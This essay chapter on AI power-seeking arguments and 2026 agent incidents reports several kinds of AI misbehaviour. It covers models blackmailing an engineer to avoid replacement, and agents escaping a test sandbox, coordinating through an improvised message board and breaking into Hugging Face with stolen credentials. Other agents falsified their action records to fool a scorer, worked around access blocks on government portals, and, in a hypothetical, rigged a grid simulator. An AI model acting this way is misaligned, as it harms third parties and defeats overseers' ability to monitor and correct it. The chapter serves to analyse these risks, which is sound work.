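Thorstad argues that the theorem, which directly concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, does not show that an agent would pursue catastrophic goals. Resisting shutdown would make an agent more dangerous if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but would not give it that aim. "Power" in the theorem means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which an agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek.

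The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a similarly limited result. As Thorstad reports it, if we assume very little about an agent's desires, we can expect it to favour keeping its options open, keeping its present goals and leaving less to chance. These tendencies do not imply that the agent would disempower humanity. Doing so might even close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

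Thorstad's second challenge is a thought experiment about a safe place called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If agents would really behave this way, designers could easily make them harmless. The more natural response is that any sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same and value them similarly. But that would make the number of states a poor guide to what the agent will do, and so weaken the conclusion about shutdown, which came from counting states.

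A defender of the theorem could reply that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as how much money somebody has, while the number of sheep counted matters for few. That seems right, but it assumes something about what the agent is likely to value, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

Thorstad's remaining challenge, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), is to the step from counting reward functions to predicting how an agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at -100. If we swapped the two numbers, he would be a robber. If we added blackmail, murder and many other crimes against her to the list, nearly every rearrangement of his values would favour committing a crime. He does not think this makes him lucky to be law-abiding, because his values did not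 come from shuffling numbers. In the same way, training does not choose a goal at random. He adds that a theorem which assumes almost nothing about designers can show at most that they need to exercise some judgement.

This is a sound objection to using the theorem to estimate a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that does not reward bad kinds of power-seeking. The case for expecting an agent to avoid shutdown is stronger when based on a particular objective. If the assistant scores its plans only by its owner's power, it has no reason to value shutting down when she asks, and shutting down lowers the score if nobody continues its work. For this argument to hold, the designer only has to leave something out, which happens often.

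An older model, which Thorstad also discusses, fits omissions better. In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares imagined a universe divided into regions, with an agent that adds up how much it values the state of each region and moves resources between them. The agent prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to if it can use the resources to produce more of what it values elsewhere. An assistant that placed no value on its owner's suppliers would treat them as one of those regions. Thorstad objects that a result like this depends on how the agent weighs one thing against another and has little to do with instrumental convergence. The model therefore cannot settle whether a trained agent would give people so little weight.

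### When power is the assigned goal

The firm owner asked for power directly, so we don't need to show that some other goal would lead her assistant to seek it. The assistant's own access is still a means to that goal. In most plans it acts on her behalf, and it can do more with the passwords and a larger budget, so seeking power for her could fairly easily lead it to seek power for itself. In theory, it could instead make her powerful by training excellent staff and then making itself unnecessary.

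The example therefore doesn't rely on the disputed inference that an AI would seek power to achieve some other goal. For the same reason, it gives no evidence about whether an assistant asked to cure a disease would discover that power is useful and decide to pursue it. Few people explicitly ask for unlimited power, although "grow the company" is a common instruction and comes fairly close.

Even for this owner, it is unclear how far the assistant would go. If it treats "as possible" as a figure of speech, it will stop long before it has tried every means. If its training has also given it a strong aversion to fraud, it may work tirelessly for her and still refuse to forge a signature. Thorstad's point about the bank applies here too, because an agent can want other things as well as power.

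How the assistant weighs these other wants matters as much as whether it has them. Suppose it scores each plan as the owner's gain minus 0.3 times the harm to other people, with all figures invented. A harmless plan with a gain of 10 scores 10. A plan with a gain of 12 and a harm of 8 scores 9.6, so the assistant prefers the harmless plan. Later it finds a plan with a gain of 1,000 and a harm of 2,000, which scores 400, and chooses that instead. Its concern for others no longer prevents harm, because the goal puts no ceiling on gain and the gain is now large enough to outweigh even enormous harm. Thorstad, who doubts that real systems will be misaligned this badly, calls the general case *rapid swamping*. A fixed rule against causing serious harm would apply however large the gain, and a limit on how much gain can count would stop ever larger gains from justifying ever larger harms.

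### Agents with several goals, or inconsistent ones

The arguments so far assume that an agent has a definite goal and pursues it consistently. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) questions that assumption. It first sets out the usual reasons for expecting advanced systems to be goal-directed. These include pressures from customers and training that turn tools into agents, and "coherence arguments", which suggest that a system with some goal-directedness will develop more. But an agent may still have many goals, or goals that are inconsistent with each other. For example, it might work hard to increase its owner's power one day, switch to adjusting the layout of a spreadsheet the next, and never return to the plan.

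Omohundro gives a version of the coherence argument. Suppose the assistant prefers a shop to a fleet of vans, a warehouse to the shop, and the vans to the warehouse, and will pay $1,000 each time to exchange what it has for something it prefers. A dealer can trade it the shop for the vans, the warehouse for the shop, and the vans for the warehouse, leaving it with the vans it started with and $3,000 less. Omohundro expects that competitors will exploit such weaknesses, and that a system able to modify itself will look for and remove them in advance.

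Bostrom himself has answered part of this argument, pointing out that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses little if it never meets anyone who would exploit them through trades, or if it refuses such trades. It also saves the effort of making its preferences consistent. The owner's assistant works in a market where other people have reason to exploit it, so it does face pressure to be consistent. But consistency doesn't make a goal large, since a perfectly consistent agent might want only a tidy inbox by five o'clock.

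Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen give a different reason to expect determined agents: long, hard tasks select for the persistent pursuit of outcomes. A project that takes months will run into obstacles that nobody foresaw, so its developers cannot train an agent on a list of correct responses. They can only reward it for reaching the result. Suppose a task has 100 obstacles, any of which would end the work if the agent gave up. An agent that gets past each one 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such tasks, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. Customers, and training that rewards finished tasks, will strongly favour the second agent.

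An agent that abandons its task partway through would not be much use for the work people most want to hand over, so if developers succeed in building agents for that work, those agents will be persistent. A persistent agent will not necessarily keep pursuing the outcome after the task has ended, or treat the law as another obstacle. Developers can reward a system for finishing and also penalise it for cheating. But they can only penalise the cheating they notice, and there is much more to check on a task that takes months.

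### Trade and lawful means

An agent that wants resources can usually buy them. For example, a haulier already has a lorry and knows the roads, so hiring him may be cheaper than ruining him and finding a replacement. Theft also makes enemies, and an owner will get better terms if their AI assistant has a reputation for keeping agreements. Bostrom acknowledges that people might arrange circumstances so that an agent can best gain resources by promoting human welfare or acting morally.

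He also explains why this would be unreliable. An agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal will stop, perhaps suddenly, when something else serves that goal better. Suppose that stealing a competitor's customer list would bring the owner $200,000 if nobody found out and cost her $2 million if somebody did, while honest advertising would bring in $50,000. If the chance of discovery is 20%, theft loses $240,000 on average, and the assistant will choose to advertise. If the chance is 2%, theft earns $156,000 on average, and the assistant will choose to steal. Theft becomes the better option when the chance falls below about 7%, which might happen because the assistant gets better at hiding what it does, without any change in its goal.

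At present, courts, banks and rivals can punish one firm's assistant severely, and it could not overpower them. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent of moderate ability would choose to prey openly on others. The threat of punishment does less to prevent harm within the law. For example, the assistant paid for the only lorry yard in the district, but the purchase still took away every choice the haulier had.

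### Blackmail in the laboratory

Experiments can test what a model will do to people when its goal is at risk. One of the best known was first run on Claude Opus 4, a language model made by the AI developer Anthropic. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Willison in *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave the model access to e-mails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

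Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* then reported tests of 16 models from several developers. The researchers deliberately left the models no harmless way to achieve their goals, and found that the models "consistently chose harm over failure". According to VentureBeat, leading models resorted to blackmail at rates between 65% and 96% when they faced both a conflict over goals and a threat of replacement. In other scenarios, models leaked sensitive defence blueprints or took actions that could have led to someone's death. In its reasoning, xAI's Grok 3 Beta described blackmail as risky and unethical, then recommended it as possibly the most effective way to get a delay.

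As with the coding agents that rewrite their own tests, understanding was not enough to restrain the model. Blackmailing an executive also goes beyond ordinary goal pursuit, since it seriously harms somebody who is in the way. It is still very far from seeking control of humanity, and the tests do not show where the models would have stopped if the stakes had been higher.

The setting was contrived. An employee who learns of an unwelcome decision can object, ask for a meeting or wait, but these models had a deadline, a secret they could use and no other useful option. Anthropic acknowledged this and said that the models preferred ethical means when they had them. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. The plot also resembles a thriller, and a system trained on human writing may have continued the story the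 way thrillers usually go. The 96% therefore measures how often a model of that period misbehaved in a situation built to make it do so, not how often such situations arise.

The result has some value even though the scenario was contrived, because widely used systems also meet rare situations. If one session in a million cornered a model in this way, and the model resorted to blackmail in 65% of those sessions, ten million sessions a day would produce six or seven cases of blackmail each day. These numbers are invented, and the real frequency may be far lower. Tests on models from the first half of 2025 also don't show how their successors behave, since developers have retrained and replaced them several times.

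Fortune (2025) reported that models placed in fictional scenarios also lied and evaded safeguards to avoid shutdown. Anthropic knew of no such misalignment in real use at the time. A year later, OpenAI's agents left their test and broke into Hugging Face.

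## What access adds, and what agents did with it in 2026

If the firm owner's assistant works out that she should own the only lorry yard in the district, somebody still has to ask the price, sign an offer and pay the deposit. How many of these steps need a person depends on the assistant's access. It helps to picture access as a ladder of six rungs:

- *Read*: the assistant can see her e-mail, contracts and bank statements.
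- *Write*: it can change records, such as her price list or the payroll.
- *Spend*: it can move her money.
- *Send in her name*: it can make offers that other people will expect her to honour.
- *Run code*: it can do things for which no program has a button, thousands of times an hour.
- *Grant access to others*: it can open accounts, give a contractor a password or start more agents.

The order is only rough, since an assistant allowed to spend $50 a month on stationery is less dangerous than one that can edit the payroll. But mistakes on the higher rungs tend to affect more people and be harder to undo. The owner can restore last week's price list from a backup, but that won't recover the work a supplier turned down because of a letter sent in her name.

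Permissions that look harmless one at a time can be powerful together. An assistant that could only read might notice that the yard's owner is short of money, but it could only tell its user. One that could only spend would pay the bills she gave it. An assistant that can read, write letters in her name and spend can find out that the yard is for sale, agree a price and pay the deposit before she has opened the first e-mail. She had a sensible reason for each permission (sorting her post, answering suppliers, paying invoices), but she granted none of them so that it could buy a yard. Six permissions can combine in 57 ways, counting every set of two or more, and hardly anyone considers any of these combinations when granting permissions.

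OpenAI drew a similar lesson about its own network in an August 2026 technical report. It wrote that agents can combine permissions, credentials and software flaws into routes that nobody would notice by assessing each weakness separately.

The owner granted all the access described so far. An agent can also *obtain* access that no authorized person gave it, for instance by using a password left in a public file. The owner can list and withdraw the permissions she granted, but she has no list of the access her assistant found. Some cases fall between granted and obtained access, because a website lets any program do something its operators never meant to offer. The assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation is one such case, since the booking system accepted the cancellation.

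### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task named a flaw in a program and asked an agent to use it to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

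OpenAI gave each agent a computer environment with ordinary programming tools. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the open internet, though they could use some shared internal services. It switched off the filters that normally block attacks to measure the models' full capabilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the named flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13.

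Some agents reached the public internet from July 8. Two days later, one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shared them with the others. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of the servers that handle its datasets, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from controlling a single server process to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

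OpenAI had granted the agents permission to read and run code inside a closed space. They obtained the ability to read private data, write to other people's repositories and run code on other people's machines. They also reached the top rung of the ladder. When OpenAI's staff cleaned up the company's own systems on July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A day earlier, agents running on a different model had found material left over from the first group and used it to regain administrator access. The access outlasted the agents that first obtained it, so stopping the program responsible may not end an incident.

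The victims were Hugging Face, some of its users, and OpenAI itself, whose research systems the agents compromised. The agents also used an outsider's account on another service and a computing environment rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal as staging posts. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had about two months of warnings before the Hugging Face breach. On May 8, an agent given a spreadsheet task that was accidentally impossible tried to break out to the internet. On May 26, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, an internal service failed after agents overloaded it, and responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the holes it knew of and resumed testing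 on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the breach to signs that the company "missed and failed to act on".

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, worried as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on July 20, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and made this public on July 21.

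### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI first said that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026), which quotes this statement, infers that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out, fairly cautiously, what it could do. OpenAI's August technical report gives much the same explanation as its first statement, that the agents looked online for solutions in order to cheat.

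*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the inquiry, reports that the agents on the message board had a universal cheat for the test within four hours. The cheat let them produce the flag for any task. They began attacking Hugging Face about two days later, although an agent that only wanted an answer should have stopped once it had one.

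According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents carried on because they had concluded, from a published paper about ExploitGym, that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by any route other than the intended one. Some 700 agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, partly because other runs of the test were stored there. They hoped those runs would show how the scorer worked, so that they could make a stolen flag look honestly won. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and an agent could have passed by handing in the flag.

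These accounts imply different effective goals. If the agents were trying to find answers, the trouble came mostly from impossible tasks, and better tasks would remove most of it. The message board supports this account, since the 22 per cent of tasks that no model had solved made up 93 per cent of those discussed there. If the agents were trying to get a pass from the scorer, anything that might reveal the cheating was also an obstacle, including the records people rely on to find out what happened. There is evidence for this too. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts the investigators studied expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small falsifications that worked. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer and never about fooling people.

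Neither goal quite explains why some agents gave up their own chances to help the group. Some volunteered for experiments whose failure would almost certainly ruin their own task, and others recruited volunteers from among agents with little budget left. Some of these agents had less to lose than it seems, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But the investigators also found a general inclination to help "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90 per cent joined in. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the task. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official channel, and it believes this habit carried over to the improvised one.

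An assistant that wants the firm owner to be powerful and finds the job impossible might look for a forbidden way to do it. One that wants a good score on her power, measured by a monthly statement of her net worth, has a reason to falsify the statement. An assistant inclined to help its peers could behave well by itself but still join a scheme started by a supplier's assistant, so testing it alone would not reveal the risk.

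Of the three, a goal of passing the check by any available means seems to fit best, and the agents' readiness to help other agents seems to have spread it. This goal also fits what OpenAI found when it reviewed the models' training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It got hold of the hidden original, copied it and received a positive reward. During at least one training run behind the model that led the attack, agents increasingly probed parts of the system outside their task. OpenAI had meant to reward agents for solving problems, but it sometimes rewarded them for bypassing the problems instead. Its developers had also trained this model to be persistent, and they found that agents were more likely to use forbidden methods the longer they worked.

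Nobody had asked for power here, unlike in the running example, but the agents collected credentials, computers and administrator rights because these helped with a test score. This is evidence for part of the claim that Thorstad doubts, that agents will pursue generally useful resources and not merely find them useful. However, the setting was unusually favourable to this behaviour. The task was to break into software, so the agents had the skill and a reason to treat barriers as problems to solve. They also pursued access only as far as they thought the score required, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether an agent would try to disempower anybody.

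The evidence about motives also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and saw about 1,300 full transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact confidential material, although the investigators say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Fortune (2026) points out that the inquiry left out the agents' separate break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The finding about the scorer is better supported than most, because the message board contains a lot of work on how to fool the scorer.

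### Data portals, a wiki and a gym

In another case, an agent broke into a system during a research task that, unlike ExploitGym, did not call for hacking. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine, in what TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes as an internal test of its abilities. It went to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where academics can look up aggregate figures. The agent had the same access to the portal as any visitor. When the portal blocked it from some information, the agent got in anyway and reached files that were not public.

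OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no sign that patient records were involved. TechRadar reports that the agent apparently also wrote files to an internal server. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that blocks had clearly been telling the agent "no" and that it had found a way round them.

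Nobody noticed the intrusion until August 11, 54 days later, when OpenAI found it in a review prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the agency responsible, which it did by e-mailing a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese was disappointed by the delay and promised that the investigation would also cover why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The case involved little harm, but the time it took to detect the agent's unauthorised access is more worrying than in the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim noticed within days.

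The newest case is milder still. In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that its model Claude had collected voting statistics from the state of Georgia using a method nobody had asked it to use. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* (2026) links the case to an October 9 company blog post about an Anthropic researcher who was using a model called Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project that needed public data. The state's website issued digital access tokens to visitors. CBS News' *Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say* reports that Claude learned this from an old copy of the site, requested a token without being instructed to, and used it to query the state's data.

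Claude obtained only totals. Both Anthropic and Georgia say that it did not enter the voter registration system, see any individual's record or change anything. They have disagreed over whether it bypassed a barrier. Anthropic first described the data as normally available for a fee. Georgia's officials replied on October 26 that the data was free on their public data hub, and that Anthropic had since confirmed that Claude had bypassed no paywall, according to Outlook India's *Claude AI, Georgia Voter Data and the 2026 US Midterms Paywall Dispute* (2026). If the officials are right, Claude did little more than any member of the public could have done.

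There were other such cases. Cybernews' *Claude randomly accessed voter data in US state Georgia* quotes the October post as saying Claude worked around restrictions on data "gated by a token or a fee", sometimes on US government agencies' websites. Anthropic judged that the incidents in the post had "minimal real-world impact", notified each agency and briefed the White House. The repetition is more informative than any single case. The model seems to have sometimes treated a request for payment as a technical detail, whereas a person doing the same research would usually take it as a sign to ask someone.

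Agents can also harm other people's websites by posting too much. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way around the deletions for the others to find. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and outside researchers inferred that the company's staff had found out and shut the agents down. The public learned of the episode only when those researchers published their findings in September. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed it.

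OpenAI has also described incidents in which its models exceeded the intended limits of third-party cyber evaluations and used the public internet. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that examines advanced models, ran one set of these evaluations. These models, too, ran with reduced safeguards and in conditions unlike ordinary use.

The gym booking is the main exception to this pattern, because the user was an ordinary customer of the gym and anyone could download the software. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026) identifies him as Andrew Bird, of Melbourne. He had set up OpenClaw, a free program that lets a model act on a person's behalf, with Claude as the model. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that Bird was fourth on the waiting list and had only asked whether he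 could move up when the assistant gave him the first person's place.

The assistant told Bird straight away what it had done and that it could not restore the stranger's booking. When he asked it to try, it apologised and said it should have tested the step before taking it for real. This is the quickest detection in any of the 2026 cases, and it depended entirely on the assistant reporting its own action truthfully. Nothing suggests that anyone told the stranger why the booking had vanished. It is also unclear whether anybody broke the law. The relevant Australian offences require that a person knew the change was unauthorised. Bird did not know about the change until afterwards, and the assistant, which had the information, is a program and cannot be tried in a criminal court.

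METR's collection of agent incidents reportedly held 44 by May 2026, before most of the cases described here. The number of known cases is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because it depends heavily on who looks and can rise simply when companies search harder. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing its old logs, and outsiders found the wiki posts by digging through an edit history.

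### How much the incidents prove

Some descriptions of these cases overstate what happened. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user*, calls the gym episode "Australia’s first known autonomous cyber attack", although no Australian regulator or police force has publicly called it an attack. With the partial exception of the agents that sacrificed their own runs, the systems here were doing an assigned job too persistently and with too little regard for anyone else. The phrase "rogue AI" suggests instead a system that has abandoned its instructions to follow its own plan.

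Companies also have an interest in how people see these events. Breaking into a well-defended company makes a model seem very capable, and nobody seems to be at fault if the accident could not have been expected. OpenAI's report gives some support to both impressions by describing the breach as the first known case of a group of agents mounting an unauthorised attack, and as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The second description is hard to accept in full, given the warnings from May onwards. But the main facts of the break-in do not rest on OpenAI's word alone, since Hugging Face found and reported the intrusion before it knew the cause.

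A better reason for doubt is that most of the cases came from tests or internal research, and the worst came from tests with the safeguards turned off. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software its customers get, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. It also found that the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are early and come from the company whose agents caused the breach, but a reduction is believable because the original test had removed barriers that ordinary products keep.

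A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when many agents are running and can share what they find. Only one agent had to discover the exposed Hugging Face credentials for hundreds to use them. About 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands came to the message board, so at most roughly one in sixteen joined the attack. But nearly all of those that found the board and stayed on it did join. The overall rate seems to have been low more because few agents came across the opportunity than because many declined it.

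The damage was limited partly because the agents had nothing to gain from causing more. They had administrator-level control of another company's machines, but destroying Hugging Face's data would not have improved their scores. Chance also helped. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the following day.

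The breach met every condition of the threat model except a large goal, because each task was finished once the scorer gave a pass. We therefore cannot conclude from the incidents that a system with an open-ended goal would cause a catastrophe. But they do weaken one argument that it would not, which is that an agent can only do what its owner's permissions allow. Keeping an assistant on the two lowest rungs of the ladder is not a good enough reason to feel safe, because the assistant may gain access that its owner never granted.

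One of the three investigators drew a much stronger conclusion in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last before something worse. This is a reasonable judgement about where things are heading, since hundreds of agents coordinated for days while the company running them failed to see what was going on. Whether it will be the last warning is a guess, and there have been several smaller ones in the months since.

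The inquiry left open the most important question for that forecast, whether the agents would have done more serious harm if doing so had helped them. It also did not cover how training had produced their behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine both after such incidents, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Until somebody does that work, we won't know what the agents would have refused to do for a test score, beyond the fact that they were willing to steal from a company.

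## How an error grows to catastrophic size

Hundreds of agents took part in the breach of Hugging Face over several days, yet they killed nobody and destroyed very little. A similar error would have to do many thousands of times more damage to cause a catastrophe. The size of the harm depends on six factors: how fast the system acts, how many copies of it run, whether the copies share a fault, how closely the systems they touch depend on one another, how long people take to notice, and how much of the damage they can undo.

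### Counting harmful actions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the firm owner's assistant runs as 1,000 copies. Each copy takes 60 actions an hour, and one action in 1,000 harms somebody. If the owner stops them all after 48 hours, they will have taken 2.88 million actions, 2,880 of them harmful.

The total here is the speed multiplied by the number of copies and the time to detection. An owner who noticed within an hour would have kept it to 60. If she had taken 54 days, as long as OpenAI took to find its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, it would have reached 77,760.

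Even so, 2,880 harmful actions are not yet a catastrophe. If the typical one is a wrong invoice that costs $100 to correct, the total is $288,000, which a mid-sized firm can probably survive. To reach California's threshold of $1 billion, the average harmful action would have to cost about $350,000. But this calculation holds only if each harm is small, separate and over once it has happened, and the other three factors can make all three conditions false.

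Copies of one model tend to go wrong in the same circumstances. If 1,000 copies each take one action a minute, with an error rate of one in 1,000, and they err independently, there is about one harmful action a minute, scattered among unrelated people. If they instead all make the same mistake in a rare situation that arises in one minute out of every 1,000, nothing happens for hours, and then 1,000 harmful actions come in a single minute. The average total over 48 hours is the same, but a bank can absorb one mistaken withdrawal a minute far more easily than a thousand at once. An attacker can also create the rare situation deliberately, for example by hiding instructions in a document that all the copies read. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites tests in which instructions hidden in material that coding agents read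 got them to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

Links between systems let one harm cause others. Suppose each harmful event causes, on average, half of another, because a supplier who goes unpaid sometimes fails to pay somebody else. Each original action then produces an average of two harmful events (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and the total rises from 2,880 to 5,760. If each event causes 0.9 of another, the total is 28,800. If each causes one or more, the sum has no limit, and the damage spreads until there are no more firms to reach or somebody stops it. Switching off the assistant after 48 hours doesn't stop it, because by then the unpaid suppliers are missing their own payments.

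Chin connects such cascades with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly reaches the next, small failures will sometimes combine into a disaster even when each component seems to work as intended. A supply chain with no spare stock is tightly coupled. Keeping three weeks of flour in a warehouse loosens the coupling, but an assistant maximising its owner's net worth would sell that flour as an idle asset.

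Once a system has taken an irreversible step, stopping it no longer ends the harm. Hindustan Times reports that in one of several misconfigured tests Anthropic disclosed this year, its model Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Reversing a deletion depends on having a backup. Other harms become irreversible over time. A pharmacy can make up for a late delivery of insulin on the first day, but after a week some of its customers may be dead.

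### Two precedents from the stock market

Automated trading has already produced errors that were fast, linked and expensive. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by staff at two US regulators, describes what happened. One was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the other was the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures.

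On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, investors were already nervous about the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m. a large trader, which Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned, and it could have arranged a single block sale or managed the trade by hand. Instead, it chose a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

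The program's misspecified objective used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. Volume is usually a fair proxy, because heavy trading means many willing buyers, but that afternoon much of it came from high-speed trading firms passing the same contracts back and forth. If firms traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's sales target for the next would be 900, rising to 2,700 if frightened trading raised volume to 30,000, however low the price had gone. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about twenty minutes. According to the regulators' summary, reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the main share indices were already down more than 4% and fell a further 5–6% within minutes. Many of the almost 8,000 individual shares and funds traded that day fell by 5%, 10% or even 15%.

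An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall by halting trading in E-Minis for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Buyers returned when trading resumed. Exchanges later undid part of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital, the firm's staff installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders and missed the eighth. The new set-up switched on an old function that was still on that server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that signaled to this function that an order was complete, so the function kept sending orders. On the morning of August 1, 2012, it turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and traded more than 397 million shares. An internal system had sent 97 e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody treated them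 as alarms.

Knight's staff had to stop the orders themselves, and their first attempt made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which left all eight with the fault. It took them 45 minutes to halt the orders. The SEC put the loss at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. A group of investors rescued Knight within days.

Both errors were much smaller than a catastrophe. Knight's loss was less than half of California's financial threshold, and it fell mainly on Knight. But the two programs were also extremely simple and could not plan. When the exchange paused trading, the selling program did not look for another exchange. An agent that finds ways round obstacles, as OpenAI's agents did in July, might do so. Stuart Russell, who has compared that breach to a loss of control, told a conference in November 2026 that such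 events "could easily occur in financial markets", according to Hindustan Times. The warning is reasonable, although markets have had more practice than most industries at stopping runaway software.

### A power grid with fewer outages

A hypothetical example from Marklund and colleagues shows how an agent could make a safe system dangerous while its score improves. A power company has a coding agent maintain the software that manages its grid. The agent's proxy reward depends on two measures that look sensible, the number of outages and whether its code passes periodic simulation tests meant to measure performance and risk.

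Most outages on this grid happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and the equipment shuts down to protect itself. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, and the outage count falls. The looser settings would fail the simulation tests, so the agent alters the simulator too. The company now sees fewer outages and passing test results, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has gone up.

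The agent exchanges many small, reversible failures for a rare one that is large and slow to repair. Suppose the grid used to have 40 local outages a year, 30 of them protective shutdowns lasting about an hour. The agent cuts the count to 10 by preventing those shutdowns, and customers are pleased. But on each of those 30 occasions, a line or transformer now carries more current than is safe. Usually nothing fails, which makes the new settings look justified. On the hottest day of the year, several parts of the grid are overloaded together, and equipment that would have switched off for an hour burns out instead. Its load moves to neighbouring equipment that is already overloaded. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and replacing one can take a year or more.

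The altered simulator also delays detection, perhaps until the blackout itself. If the company runs the same software in every region, each region has the same fault.

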